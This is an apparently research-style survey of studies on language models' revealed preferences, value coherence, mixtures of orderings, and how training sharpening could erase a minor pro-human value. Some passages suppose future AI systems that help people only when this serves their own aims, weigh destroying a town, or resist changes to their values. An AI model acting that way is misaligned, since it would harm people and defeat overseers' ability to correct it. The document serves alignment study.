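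They also followed two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, through training on people's or other models' judgments of which answers were better. The weights the models gave to different values changed most in the first quarter of this training. Data that emphasised harmlessness and helpfulness produced a higher weight on kindness than data that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions. The two models never converged, even when trained on the same data. Qwen gave information more weight than Llama did throughout, so the starting model seems to have mattered more than the feedback.

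The formula also shows that when a speaker rarely chooses the kinder option, most of those choices can be noise. Suppose a speaker must describe a one-star cake as either "bad" or "not amazing", and ignore face. A listener who hears "bad" gives one star a probability of 80 percent and expects 1.2 stars. A listener who hears "not amazing" gives one star a probability of 30 percent and expects 2.2 stars. Suppose also that α is 4.78, the average that Murthy and colleagues found for OpenAI's models. With no weight on kindness, the speaker says "not amazing" 0.9 percent of the time. A weight of 50 percent raises this to 51 percent, and a weight of 1 percent raises it to 1.0 percent. At a weight of 1 percent, the share of choices matches the weight, but nearly all of that share is noise that would be there with no weight on kindness.

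These weights also depend on the rating scale. The original experiment with people used 0 to 3 hearts instead of 1 to 5 stars, so a kindness weight of 0.2 doesn't mean quite the same thing for people as for language models.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem by reporting only how bad models treat one outcome as being relative to another. They gave models medical cases and asked for the probability that the patient was ill. Separately, they asked the models to diagnose the illness, rule it out, or defer. A model that could not defer and diagnosed the illness whenever it put the probability above 10 percent would be treating a missed illness as nine times as bad as a false alarm. The researchers found the ratios that best explained each model's decisions. The models were largely but not perfectly consistent.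 All of them struggled to describe the ratios that explained their own decisions, and to adopt different ones when told to.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found a similar limit in how well models report their own priorities. The models they tested chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. A formula with one weight per attribute predicted 80.4 percent of new choices. But the attribute a model named as most important was the most influential one in the formula only 61 percent of the time. Asking a model how much it cares about people would therefore be a poor substitute for observing its choices.

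As a check, Freedman and Toni replaced one of the drug attributes with an irrelevant one. The formula still identified the symmetry of the packaging as the main influence in 1.6 percent of cases, and the thickness of the label's border in 1.1 percent. Perhaps packaging did influence the models' choices very slightly, or perhaps the formula's fit was slightly inaccurate. Either way, a pro-human value that seemed to decide 1 percent of a model's choices would be hard to distinguish from an irrelevant attribute.

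### Which share the studies measure

The experiments fall on two sides of the distinction between a share of choices and a weight.

| Study | What the researchers estimated | Nearest meaning of "share" |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | How strongly free-text answers act on each value, relative to the model's average | Choices, loosely |
| Tim | How often one value outscores another | Choices |
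| Gu and colleagues | How often a model follows a principle it endorses | Choices |
| Mahajan and colleagues | The order of 16 values, from the contests each one wins | Choices, as an order only |
| Murthy and colleagues | Multipliers on information, kindness and face | Weight |
| Yamin and colleagues | The cost of one medical error relative to another | Weight, as a ratio |
| Freedman and Toni | The effect of each attribute on the odds of a choice | Weight |

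None of these experiments gives a model a budget to divide, so none measures a share of resources. Researchers have also estimated the rates at which models would trade some people's lives for others', but those rates don't show how a model would divide a budget either. Calling a cake "not amazing" instead of "bad" uses no money or electricity, so even an exact weight on that kind of kindness would not show how much a model would give up for people when its other aims could use the same resources.

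## Whether preferences become more coherent with scale and reasoning

The argument that incoherence protects minor values depends on the assumption that later models will pursue their main aims more consistently than present models do. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption by comparing weaker and stronger models, and by letting a model reason before it answers. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because the researchers use "coherence" to mean different things.

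### Cycles and utilities

Mazeika and colleagues made the best-known case that coherence rises with capability. They tested 18 open-source and five proprietary models on a list of 500 outcomes and measured capability by each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

In the largest models, the calculated probability that preferences among three randomly drawn outcomes would form a cycle was below 1 percent. It would be 25 percent for a model that tossed a coin for every comparison, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles.

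A minor pro-human value could win about 1 percent of comparisons at random in a model that looked almost perfectly transitive, with cycles in just under 1 percent of triples. Suppose a model ranks A above B and B above C, but goes against its ranking in a random 1 percent of comparisons. Reversing only A and B, or only B and C, gives a different ranking without a cycle. Reversing only A and C produces a cycle, so about 1 percent of triples would contain one.

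Mazeika and colleagues then fitted the noisy utility model introduced earlier and checked how often it predicted a language model's usual choice in held-out comparisons. Accuracy rose steadily with scale. But it counts only the usual choice, so it doesn't measure whether the other option is chosen 1 percent of the time or never.

Larger models also came closer to maximising expected utility. The researchers used the models' choices to estimate the utility of lotteries, such as a coin toss between $100 and nothing. The gap between a lottery's estimated utility and its expected utility shrank with scale, even when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election roughly matched the average utility of the individual Democratic candidates winning.

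In 20 small scenarios, larger models came closer to valuing a starting situation by its likely outcomes. This suggests that they value some things as means to other things. A coherent model could value human welfare in the same way, like the assistant described earlier that helped users only when this served its own aims.

All of these tests used forced choices or utilities fitted to them. To see whether models also followed their utilities when answering freely, the researchers asked questions such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. That is much better than chance if there are many paintings, but the models still named something else in up to 40 percent of answers.

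Larger models also had more similar utilities, which the researchers attribute to overlapping training data. If models keep becoming more alike as they grow, a successor's concern for people might depend more on what large models converge on than on how much its predecessor cared.

Mazeika and colleagues also described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models tended more strongly to give lower ratings to futures that reversed bigger utility gaps. A model that acted on these ratings might protect its minor values along with its major ones, although the results don't show that present models actively resist changes to their values. The protection would probably be weakest for minor values, because dropping a value that adds very little to any outcome's utility can only reverse preferences between outcomes that were nearly tied, and such reversals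 tended to lower the ratings least.

### Whether the trend holds up

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. When the models chose which of two questions to answer, more capable models tended to have lower rates of cycles (correlation −0.67). Some of the weaker models strongly favored whichever option came first, or whichever came second, and this alone can produce cycles. If a model always chose the first option, its choices would be random whenever the researchers shuffled the order.

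The correlation was −0.60 without the models that had the strongest habits of this kind. In a separate experiment with tasks from various occupations, it was only −0.25 after the same exclusion, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with 13 models. The researchers prefer to count every model because a cycle is incoherent whatever its cause. But the cause matters for predicting what happens to a minor value. A model that stops favouring the first option may still weigh people against its other aims exactly as before, because that habit had nothing to do with people.

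Among newer models, utility fit no longer separates small models from large ones very well. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices overall, 93.6 percent for Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion parameters, and 93.4 percent for the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2.

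Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether models would perform better on a task when offered outcomes they ranked highly as incentives. They found no reliable effect. A model can therefore rank outcomes consistently when asked without working harder to bring about the ones it ranks highly. The argument about incoherence concerns how consistently a model pursues its aims, so consistent rankings only partly support it.

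### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used a more demanding test. If a model prefers a person being happy for ten minutes over some alternative, it should also prefer that person being even happier for ten minutes over the same alternative.

The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming seven-step ladders. MINT Lab's slides about the experiment, *Incoherent Values?*, show one ladder that starts with someone feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes. The fourth step is the original outcome, in which a person is happy for ten minutes. On the seventh, the person is happier than ever before. Human reviewers identified 35 ladders that needed revision, and the researchers then used GPT-5.5 to check that the steps were in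 the right order. They kept 100 of the 146 ladders.

Each step then competed against 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each, with the options in one order for half of the trials and in the other order for the rest. For every ladder and alternative, this gives a curve of seven win rates, or 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes if the win rate never falls as the outcome improves:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇

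On average, 59.5 percent of curves passed. The models chose the higher of two steps from the same ladder 97.3 percent of the time, but they had more trouble comparing a step with something outside the ladder. For example, GLM-4.5 Hybrid had to choose between a person's happiness and saving an alligator from death. It chose happiness less often when the person would be happy than when they would be only mildly happy, and less often on the top step than on the one below.

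The researchers tested six models with reasoning both off and on. The table also gives the share of curves with a statistically significant trend across the steps.

| Model | Curves that passed, reasoning off → on | Curves with a significant trend, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% |
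| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the pass rate in five of the six models, and by far the most in the GPT-5.4 family. Size had no such clear effect. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger standard GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters and no reasoning, passed on 60.0 percent of its curves, slightly more than standard GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one, may make the small model more coherent, but they didn't test this.

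### Is the ladder test too strict?

A single small dip makes a whole curve fail, such as when a model chooses happiness in 10 of 20 trials on one step and 9 of 20 on the next. If each of the six moves up a ladder had an independent 8 percent chance of producing a dip, about 61 percent of curves would pass, which is close to the average the researchers found. That average is therefore compatible with models putting more than nine out of ten neighbouring steps in the right order.

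Ajayi and colleagues anticipated this objection. They fitted each set of win rates with the closest curve that never reversed direction, and these curves accounted for about 93 percent of the variation on average. They also found that knowing an outcome's step on the ladder helped predict choices they had held back. They conclude that the models respond to the steps but don't keep them in order. The results do rule out that the models ignored the steps, but the close fit also supports the objection, because it means that most of the dips were small compared with the overall trend.

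The strictness matters most for the GLM-4.5 base model, which was trained only to predict text. Only 10.1 percent of its curves passed, compared with 79.5 percent for the assistant version. MINT Lab treats this as evidence that further training makes models more coherent. But the researchers used the base model's exact probabilities instead of counting its answers. Exact probabilities almost never tie, so a curve would fail if it dipped by a fraction of a percent, even if it might have passed had the researchers counted 20 answers. The closest ordered curve accounted for 96 percent of the variation in the base model's results, a better fit than for nearly every other model.

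The test is also lenient in that a flat curve passes. A model that saved the alligator every time would pass, however happy the person would otherwise have been. It might coherently rank an alligator's life above any ten minutes of happiness, or it might be ignoring the difference between the steps. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate but also the smallest share of curves with a significant trend, and its average win rates hardly changed from step to step. Reasoning reduced the share of curves with a significant trend in all six models, so some of the improvement in pass rates may come from flatter curves.

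Because of this, even a perfect score on the test wouldn't show whether the minor value in the running example had survived. If the test compared a series of increasing benefits to people with a fixed gain for a system's other aims, a successor with no concern for people would pass by choosing its other aims every time. A successor that gave people a small, stable weight would pass too.

The ladder results conflict less than they seem to with a cycle rate below 1 percent. A failed curve isn't always a preference cycle, although MINT Lab describes it as one. If the win rate falls from 95 percent to 90 percent, the model still usually prefers both steps to the alternative, so its usual choices contain no cycle. A cycle appears only when a dip crosses 50 percent. The outcomes on a ladder are also close together by design, whereas three outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 are usually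 far apart. A model can easily rank a large benefit above a trivial one and still choose erratically between two similar benefits.

A value with a very small weight decides a choice only when the options are otherwise nearly equal, so performance on close choices matters more for the weak pro-human value than performance on random triples. But each ladder varies only one property, and Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test how models trade off competing properties.

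Coherence also varied by topic. With reasoning off, the average pass rate was 68 percent for ladders about life and species and 38 percent for ladders about personal freedom. Among the models tested with reasoning on, the figures were 89 and 39 percent. The first topic had only four ladders and the second only three, so the exact numbers may not mean much. But if reasoning mainly helps where a model is already fairly coherent, some of its values could become coherent long before others.

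### Errors that lean and errors that scatter

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues asked a different question. When a model fails, does it fail the same way every time? They split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias, because its average answer is 10, but has a variance of 9. The two models have the same total error. The researchers call the fraction of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

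The researchers gave models science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Long attempts were much more scattered than short attempts at the same question, so the rise was not only because hard questions take longer. About as many of the long attempts were correct as of the short ones.

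As models in the Qwen3 family grew, their errors on easy questions became more consistent. Their errors on the hardest questions tended to become more scattered, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models had less consistent error (bias) and less scattered error (variance), but bias fell faster, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

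These results don't necessarily contradict the finding that reasoning improves performance on the ladders, because the two studies made different comparisons. Ajayi and colleagues compared the same model with reasoning off and on, while Hägele and colleagues mostly compared long and short attempts by models that were already reasoning. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. A larger budget therefore seems to help a little, though unusually long attempts may be a sign that the model is struggling with the question. Averaging several answers helped more reliably. Variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, as statistical theory predicts, and bias stayed the same.

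### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

The paper drew several critical responses on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the paper's definition of incoherence has little to do with what people usually mean by the word. Under that definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would be perfectly coherent, while a superb model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would be very incoherent, which would be little evidence that it couldn't pursue a harmful goal. The post also argues that the paper emphasizes its results selectively, because coherence stayed the same or increased in most of the comparisons between model sizes.

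One of the paper's authors replied that the relationship with size was positive in two of the three main settings and mixed in the third. One of those two was a survey in which people judged the intelligence and coherence of various animals, people, organisations and AI models, which is weak evidence about language models. The author also defended the measure as a way to learn how very capable systems will fail. A system that consistently schemed against its developers would show up as bias. Another author accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

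Other critics doubted what the experiments could establish. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a plausible hypothesis unrelated to the models would predict the same results. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main observation but argues that "incoherence" covers at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. A commenter noted that in some games the best strategy is to act unpredictably, which the measure would treat as incoherent however well the system played. The finding about longer reasoning held up better in this dispute than the claims about scale. Even the first critic thought the paper could fairly have reported that error-incoherence increases with the length of the task.

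The running example shows that this measure is very different from consistency of values. Suppose a model faces the same conflict 100 times and chooses the pro-human option once and its other aims 99 times. The pro-human option is scored as 1 and the other option as 0. If the pro-human option is the correct answer, the squared bias is 0.9801 and the variance is 0.0099, so variance makes up only 1 percent of the error. If the other option is correct, the squared bias is 0.0001 and the variance is unchanged, so variance makes up 99 percent of the error. The model's choices are the same in both cases, but its error-incoherence rises from 1 percent to 99 percent because the researcher changed the target.

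Testing whether a model's values are consistent doesn't require a target. A researcher compares the model's choices with one another, for example by checking whether its preference for A over B fits with its preferences about C. Error-incoherence, measured against a target of good behaviour, would be low for a model with perfectly consistent but terrible values, and also for a model that had no values and always chose option B.

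### Guessing what someone else would pay

Models can also be inconsistent when they apply someone else's values. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of what a user wanted in a flight, apartment or hotel, and asked for the highest price the user would pay for each item. They also showed the models two items with listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the user to have no preference between them.

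The answers to these two questions should agree. Suppose a model's answer to one is that the user would pay up to $400 for a flight listed at $350, and up to $300 for a flight listed at $220. The first flight is then worth $50 more to the user than its price, and the second $80 more, so the second could rise by $30 before the user stopped preferring it. If the model's other answer is that the second flight would have to become $10 cheaper to match the first, the two answers disagree about which flight the user prefers.

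The two methods disagreed by more than chance could explain in 42 to 88 percent of the comparisons, depending on the model, and clearly favoured opposite options in 2 to 13 percent. The researchers also fitted a single set of values to all of a model's answers in each group of questions. The typical remaining error was 2 to 6 percent of the price for flights and apartments, but 19 to 45 percent for hotels.

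The most capable models had no clear advantage. Claude Opus 4.8 gave clearly opposite answers in 6 of 48 comparisons, more than any other model, while Qwen 3.6 27B did so once. Qwen's low count doesn't show that it is the most coherent, because its remaining error on hotels was the largest of the six models, and contradictions are harder to establish when answers vary a lot between attempts.

These models were estimating what somebody else wanted, so their contradictions don't show that their own values conflict. The test also assumes that a dollar matters equally however much the user has already spent. People are often inconsistent about what they would pay, and Ford and colleagues didn't test any people for comparison. Still, the models' numbers changed with the form of the question, even though the description of the user stayed the same. A researcher who used two kinds of question to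 estimate a model's weight on human welfare might likewise get two different weights, even if the model's concern for people were the same.

### Which kind of coherence rises

Among models released up to early 2026, more capable ones are better at ranking very different outcomes without contradicting themselves. Some of this improvement may come from no longer choosing options by their position. The newer models that Zhou and Ackerman tested had little room left to improve on this kind of test. Keeping similar outcomes in order seems to depend more on whether a model reasons than on its size, though GLM-4.5 Hybrid got worse with reasoning. Every model that Ford and colleagues tested still has difficulty giving numbers that agree across different kinds of question. Those models are the newest in any of these experiments, but none was released after Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash,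 so it is unclear whether later models do better.

If coherence continues to develop in this order, a system's strong preferences will become consistent before its weak ones. The system could reliably choose its main aims over trivial gains for people but remain erratic when the two were nearly balanced, which is when a weak pro-human value affects its choices. A successor could then score much better on most tests of coherence without treating people much differently.

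What happens after that depends on why the results of close contests vary. Mazeika and colleagues' utility model assumes they vary because of random noise added to a single ranking. But *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports inconsistencies, in every model and dataset it covers, that no single ranking with independent random noise could produce.

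## When the blend comes from chance: several orderings in one model

Suppose a system has 100 complete rankings of everything it could bring about. One ranking puts human welfare first, and the other 99 put it last. For each decision, the system draws one ranking at random and follows it. Each ranking is consistent, but the system isn't, because it follows different rankings for different decisions. This mixture of orderings is the simplest way for a minor pro-human value to receive a proportional share. The system has a 1 percent chance of drawing the pro-human ranking, so it favors people in about 1 percent of conflicts. If every decision concerns the same amount of electricity, people also get about 1 percent of the electricity.

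People get their 1 percent share only on average, over many separate decisions. If one decision settles everything, they have a 1 percent chance of getting everything and otherwise get nothing. If the system considers destroying a town on ten occasions, the town survives only if the pro-human ranking comes up all ten times, which has a probability of 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰.

A system with a single ranking can also choose the pro-human option 1 percent of the time if it applies the ranking with noise, as in the utility model of Mazeika and colleagues. Noise seldom overcomes a large gap in utility, so such a system chooses the pro-human option mostly when doing so sacrifices little of its other aims. A mixture chooses it in 1 percent of conflicts, however large the sacrifice. An observer could therefore look for a mixture by increasing the sacrifice and checking whether the rate stays the same.

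### Evidence of more than one ordering

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young looked for mixtures of orderings in seven open-weight models. The models compared every pair of items in four lists of 50, choosing the funnier of two jokes, the US city with more people, the isotope with the longer half-life, and which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice. The car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million human decisions. Each pair appeared repeatedly, in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

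The researchers first tested whether one ranking plus noise could account for the answers. If each item has one score, and the noise is the same for every item, then A's lead over C is A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. So when A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A should beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates:

p(A, C) ≥ max( p(A, B), p(B, C) )

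They measured how far the answers fell short of this on average. They then fitted the best single ranking, without assuming a particular formula for the noise, and used it to generate 1,000 artificial datasets. For nearly every model and task, the real answers fell short by more than the artificial ones did. The result held within each wording and presentation order. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

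The test assumes that the noise is the same for every item, so a single ranking with uneven noise can fail it. Mazeika and colleagues' formula gives each outcome its own spread. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and spreads of 0.2, 0.2 and 2. Under the formula, A beats B 96 percent of the time and B beats C 60 percent of the time, but A beats C only 69 percent of the time. Such a ranking couldn't produce GPT-OSS's cycle, though, because under the formula the option with the higher average utility always wins more than half the time.

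A mixture of orderings can produce cycles. If a model is equally likely to draw the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, it will choose A over B two times out of three, and likewise B over C and C over A. An election can produce the same result even when each voter has a consistent ranking. Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts" and suggest that the different orderings come from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and from raters who applied different standards during training.

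Their mixture model gives the probability that item i beats item j as

P(i beats j) = Σₖ πₖ × [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)) ]

Here πₖ is the probability of drawing ordering k, θᵢₖ is item i's score in that ordering, and αₖ is the chance that the answer is a coin toss regardless of the scores. The mixture could have up to five orderings. On pairs held out from fitting, it usually predicted the answers at least as well as a single ordering did. It helped most with the moral dilemmas and the half-lives, and little or not at all with the cities and the jokes.

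They counted the orderings with exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), which equals 2 for two equally likely orderings and falls toward 1 as the probability of one ordering approaches 1. An asterisk in the table marks an estimate from a fit that didn't converge reliably.

| | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | Cities | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
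| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Humans | 2.57 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The minor pro-human value would be hard to find this way. If one ordering has 1 percent of the probability and another has 99 percent, the count is only 1.06. The method also recovered the least likely orderings less accurately on artificial data with five known orderings.

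An extra ordering may reflect a mistake rather than a value. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver as the 41st-largest city in its main ordering but third in two others, which had probabilities of 29 and 12 percent, presumably because of an error about Denver. A rare ordering that seemed to favour people could likewise come from a recurring mistake about what an option would do to them.

### Whether larger models settle on one ordering

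Human answers to the moral dilemmas split into three orderings, with shares of 59, 26 and 15 percent. The most common one ranks children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. The second ranks law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, above children and pregnant women. Google's Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering, which resembled the most common human one (correlation 0.68). The second human ordering therefore seems to account for none of Gemma 4's choices. If models absorb a mixture of human values and later training keeps only the largest part, an ordering with a 1 percent share is unlikely to survive.

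The older, smaller Gemma 3 12B had about two orderings on the same dilemmas, and Chawla and colleagues see the difference as consistent with models becoming more aligned with people as they get larger. But the two models also belong to different generations. Their overall rankings are almost unrelated (correlation 0.06), so Gemma 4 isn't just Gemma 3 with the randomness removed. Qwen 3.6 35B, which is slightly larger than Gemma 4, had nearly three orderings.

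The pattern reverses on jokes, where Gemma 4 had about three orderings and Gemma 3 had one. The jokes count is less certain because the mixture improved predictions only a little on that task. But Gemma 4's count of one for the moral dilemmas is also in doubt, because its answers there failed the test for a single ordering with uniform noise, and by a larger margin than its answers about jokes did. Uneven noise might explain this. The researchers acknowledge that noise correlated across items could look like several orderings, and that nobody has yet confirmed the orderings independently, for instance by examining the models' reasoning or internal activity.

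A much larger study bears on size more directly. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and a trillion parameters. Takemoto estimated how strongly nine features of a dilemma, such as the victims' ages and whether they were crossing legally, affected each model's choices, and then calculated the distance D between those nine effects and the human averages. With S for the number of parameters, the best fit was

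D ∝ S^−0.10

A tenfold increase in size therefore reduces the distance by about 21 percent. Size accounted for half of the variation in this fit. Models that reasoned at length were closer to the human averages, especially among the smaller models. The larger models also differed less from one another in their distance from humans.

Takemoto suggests that larger models may be converging on a common moral profile or that each may be becoming more consistent internally, but doesn't settle which. A model can be close to the human average without having a single ordering. If 60 percent of people always spared a child over an executive and 40 percent always did the reverse, a model that spared the child 60 percent of the time would match the average exactly, while a model that always followed the majority would be further away. So larger models could be getting closer to the human average while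 keeping several orderings.

### Evidence against mixtures

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) found much less sign of mixtures. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to answering "1" or "2", rather than collecting repeated answers. The five models, six levels of severity and two presentation orders gave 60 sets of choices.

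If a model draws from consistent rankings, then whenever a ranking puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C. The probabilities must therefore satisfy

p(A, B) + p(B, C) − p(A, C) ≤ 1

Only 13 of the 60 sets fit any mixture of rankings. In 36 sets, the model's choices followed a single ranking at least half the time, but in only 8 did they follow one at least 90 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 accounted for 6 of those 8.

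The test for a mixture is strict. A model that judged A worse than B 99 percent of the time, B worse than C 99 percent of the time, and A worse than C 97 percent of the time would fail by one percentage point. Some of the 47 failures may be this small. The researchers also turned reasoning off because they needed the probabilities for the first word of each answer, so models that think before answering might do better.

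Their results cast more doubt on pooling answers. After the researchers averaged each model's probabilities across severities and presentation orders, four of the five models fit a mixture, including Gemini, which had not fit one in any of its 12 separate sets. Chawla and colleagues repeated their test of a single ordering within each wording and order, but they counted orderings from pooled answers. Some of the orderings they found could therefore come from differences between prompts.

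Wasson and colleagues compared 30 pairs of sets, and in 26 of them, swapping the two acts changed the ranking or the set of violations. In one case, xAI's Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven violations before the swap and as the second least bad after it. Shuffling the order makes such a reversal look like chance, and the frequency of each answer doesn't show whether a successor whose answers didn't depend on the order would treat physical harm as very bad or as almost trivial.

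### What happens when the randomness goes

Suppose, even so, that the 1 percent does come from chance. As with the remarks about a cake, let the probability of choosing an option be proportional to e^(βU), with β for reliability. For a pro-human option h and a rival r, the odds are

P(h) / P(r) = e^(β(U_h − U_r))

Doubling β squares the odds, so 1:99 becomes 1:9,801, and people's share of choices falls from 1 percent to about 0.01 percent. Tripling β cubes the odds, so people win about one decision in a million. If people instead start out winning 99 percent of a certain kind of conflict, doubling β raises this to 99.99 percent.

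Developers already do something like this to language models. Halving a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, squares the odds between two one-word answers. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) applies the same operation to whole answers by raising the probability of each to a power and rescaling. This improved accuracy on reasoning problems by about as much as reinforcement learning. A model trained to imitate the sharpened answers kept most of the gain on a set of mathematics problems. Training can therefore make sharpening a lasting feature of a model rather than a setting that users can change.

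Ordinary training may sharpen models too. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, cite growing evidence that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers mainly makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce. That evidence concerns reasoning problems, and training may affect conflicts between values differently.

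Training on human preferences is closer to the running example. Developers usually reward a model for answers that raters prefer and penalise it for moving too far from the starting model. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that, with typical penalties, the optimum of this training raises the shares of raters who prefer each answer to the 10th or even 100th power. If 80 percent of raters prefer one answer and 20 percent prefer another, and the starting model favours neither, the 10th power gives the majority's answer 99.9999 percent of the time. An answer that 1 percent of raters preferred would appear about once in 10²⁰ attempts. Real training may not reach this optimum, but it pushes the model towards it.

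A milder penalty doesn't solve the problem if the starting model already leans the same way as the raters. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes a case where training multiplies the starting model's odds by the raters' odds. If both are 1:99, the result is again 1:9,801. In experiments with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, minority preferences collapsed.

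Taking a majority vote among several answers also removes randomness. If a system draws an ordering five times for each decision and goes with the majority, an ordering with a probability of 1 percent has to come up at least three times to win a conflict:

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

It would win about once in 100,000 decisions. Larger minority orderings would keep much more of their share. An ordering with 26 percent of the probability, like the one that protects high-status people in the human data, would win 11 percent of the votes.

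If a minor value's share comes only from randomness, removing the randomness removes the share. But the share may not come only from randomness, because the main ordering may itself favour people in some conflicts, as the power system's formula did with the town's pump.

The "everything else" in the running example might also be divided. Suppose two orderings have 49.5 percent of the probability each and rank two possible projects in opposite order. The pro-human ordering has the remaining 1 percent and ranks the project that does less damage to people first. That project then has 50.5 percent support, so a vote among enough draws would almost always choose it. If both large orderings ranked the more damaging project first, the vote would almost always choose that one instead.

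Developers could also train a model to keep minority preferences. Slocum and colleagues add a separate reward for variety. If the starting model is neutral, one setting of this reward makes an answer's probability match the share of raters who prefer it. They got the best results with a setting that produced less variety, possibly because some disagreement among raters is error that a model should not reproduce. A developer who mistook the pro-human 1 percent for error would have the same reason to remove it.

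### Keeping the lottery on purpose

A coherent system might keep the lottery as a policy, and its choices could then look just like the old ones. *Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving* (2023) notes that the e^(βU) pattern fits an agent that deliberately spreads its choices just as well as it fits one with noisy utilities.

A system that maximises expected utility, and whose utility depends only on final results, has no reason to prefer a lottery. A 1 percent chance for people has an expected utility of 0.01 × U_h + 0.99 × U_r, which lies between the utilities of the two options. If the system rates its other aims higher, giving people any chance lowers the expected utility. If it is indifferent between the two, it loses nothing by drawing lots, but it also loses nothing by giving people no chance.

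The system would prefer the lottery only if it valued chances themselves. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson discuss an example from the economist Peter Diamond in which someone has one indivisible good to give to either Robbie or Bobbie. The two are equally deserving, yet many people would rather toss a coin than give the good to one of them outright. Bradley and Stefánsson explain this preference by supposing that a 50% chance of getting the good is worth more than half as much as the good itself.

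A system with this attitude might still give people much less than a 1 percent chance. Suppose it weights the value of people's chance at 0.01 and the value of its other aims' chance at 0.99. If the value of a chance grows with its square root, the lottery the system prefers gives people one chance in 9,802. If the value grows with the logarithm of the chance, they get exactly one chance in 100.

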